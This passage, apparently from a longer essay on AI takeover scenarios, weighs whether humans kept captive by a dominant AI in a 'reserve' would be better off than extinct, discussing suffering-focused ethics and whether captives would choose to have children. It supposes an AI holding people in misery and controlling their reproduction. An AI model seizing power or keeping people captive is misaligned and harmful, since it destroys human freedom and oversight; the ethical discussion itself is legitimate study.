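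But the remnant could also grow while remaining captive. An AI that kept 5,000 people in misery might later find a use for five billion, and if that was more likely than a good recovery, the possibility of growth would make the remnant's survival worse. People who think preventing severe suffering matters more than creating happiness would want a much higher chance of recovery before accepting that risk. The people who suffered in captivity would not enjoy freedom themselves unless it came within their lifetimes.

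People in a reserve might not agree that their lives were worse than nothing. People in prisons and refugee camps often want very much to go on living, and some choose to have children there. If the people in a reserve could decide freely whether to have children, their choice would be some evidence of whether they thought life there was worth passing on. An AI that needed the next generation might not give them that choice.
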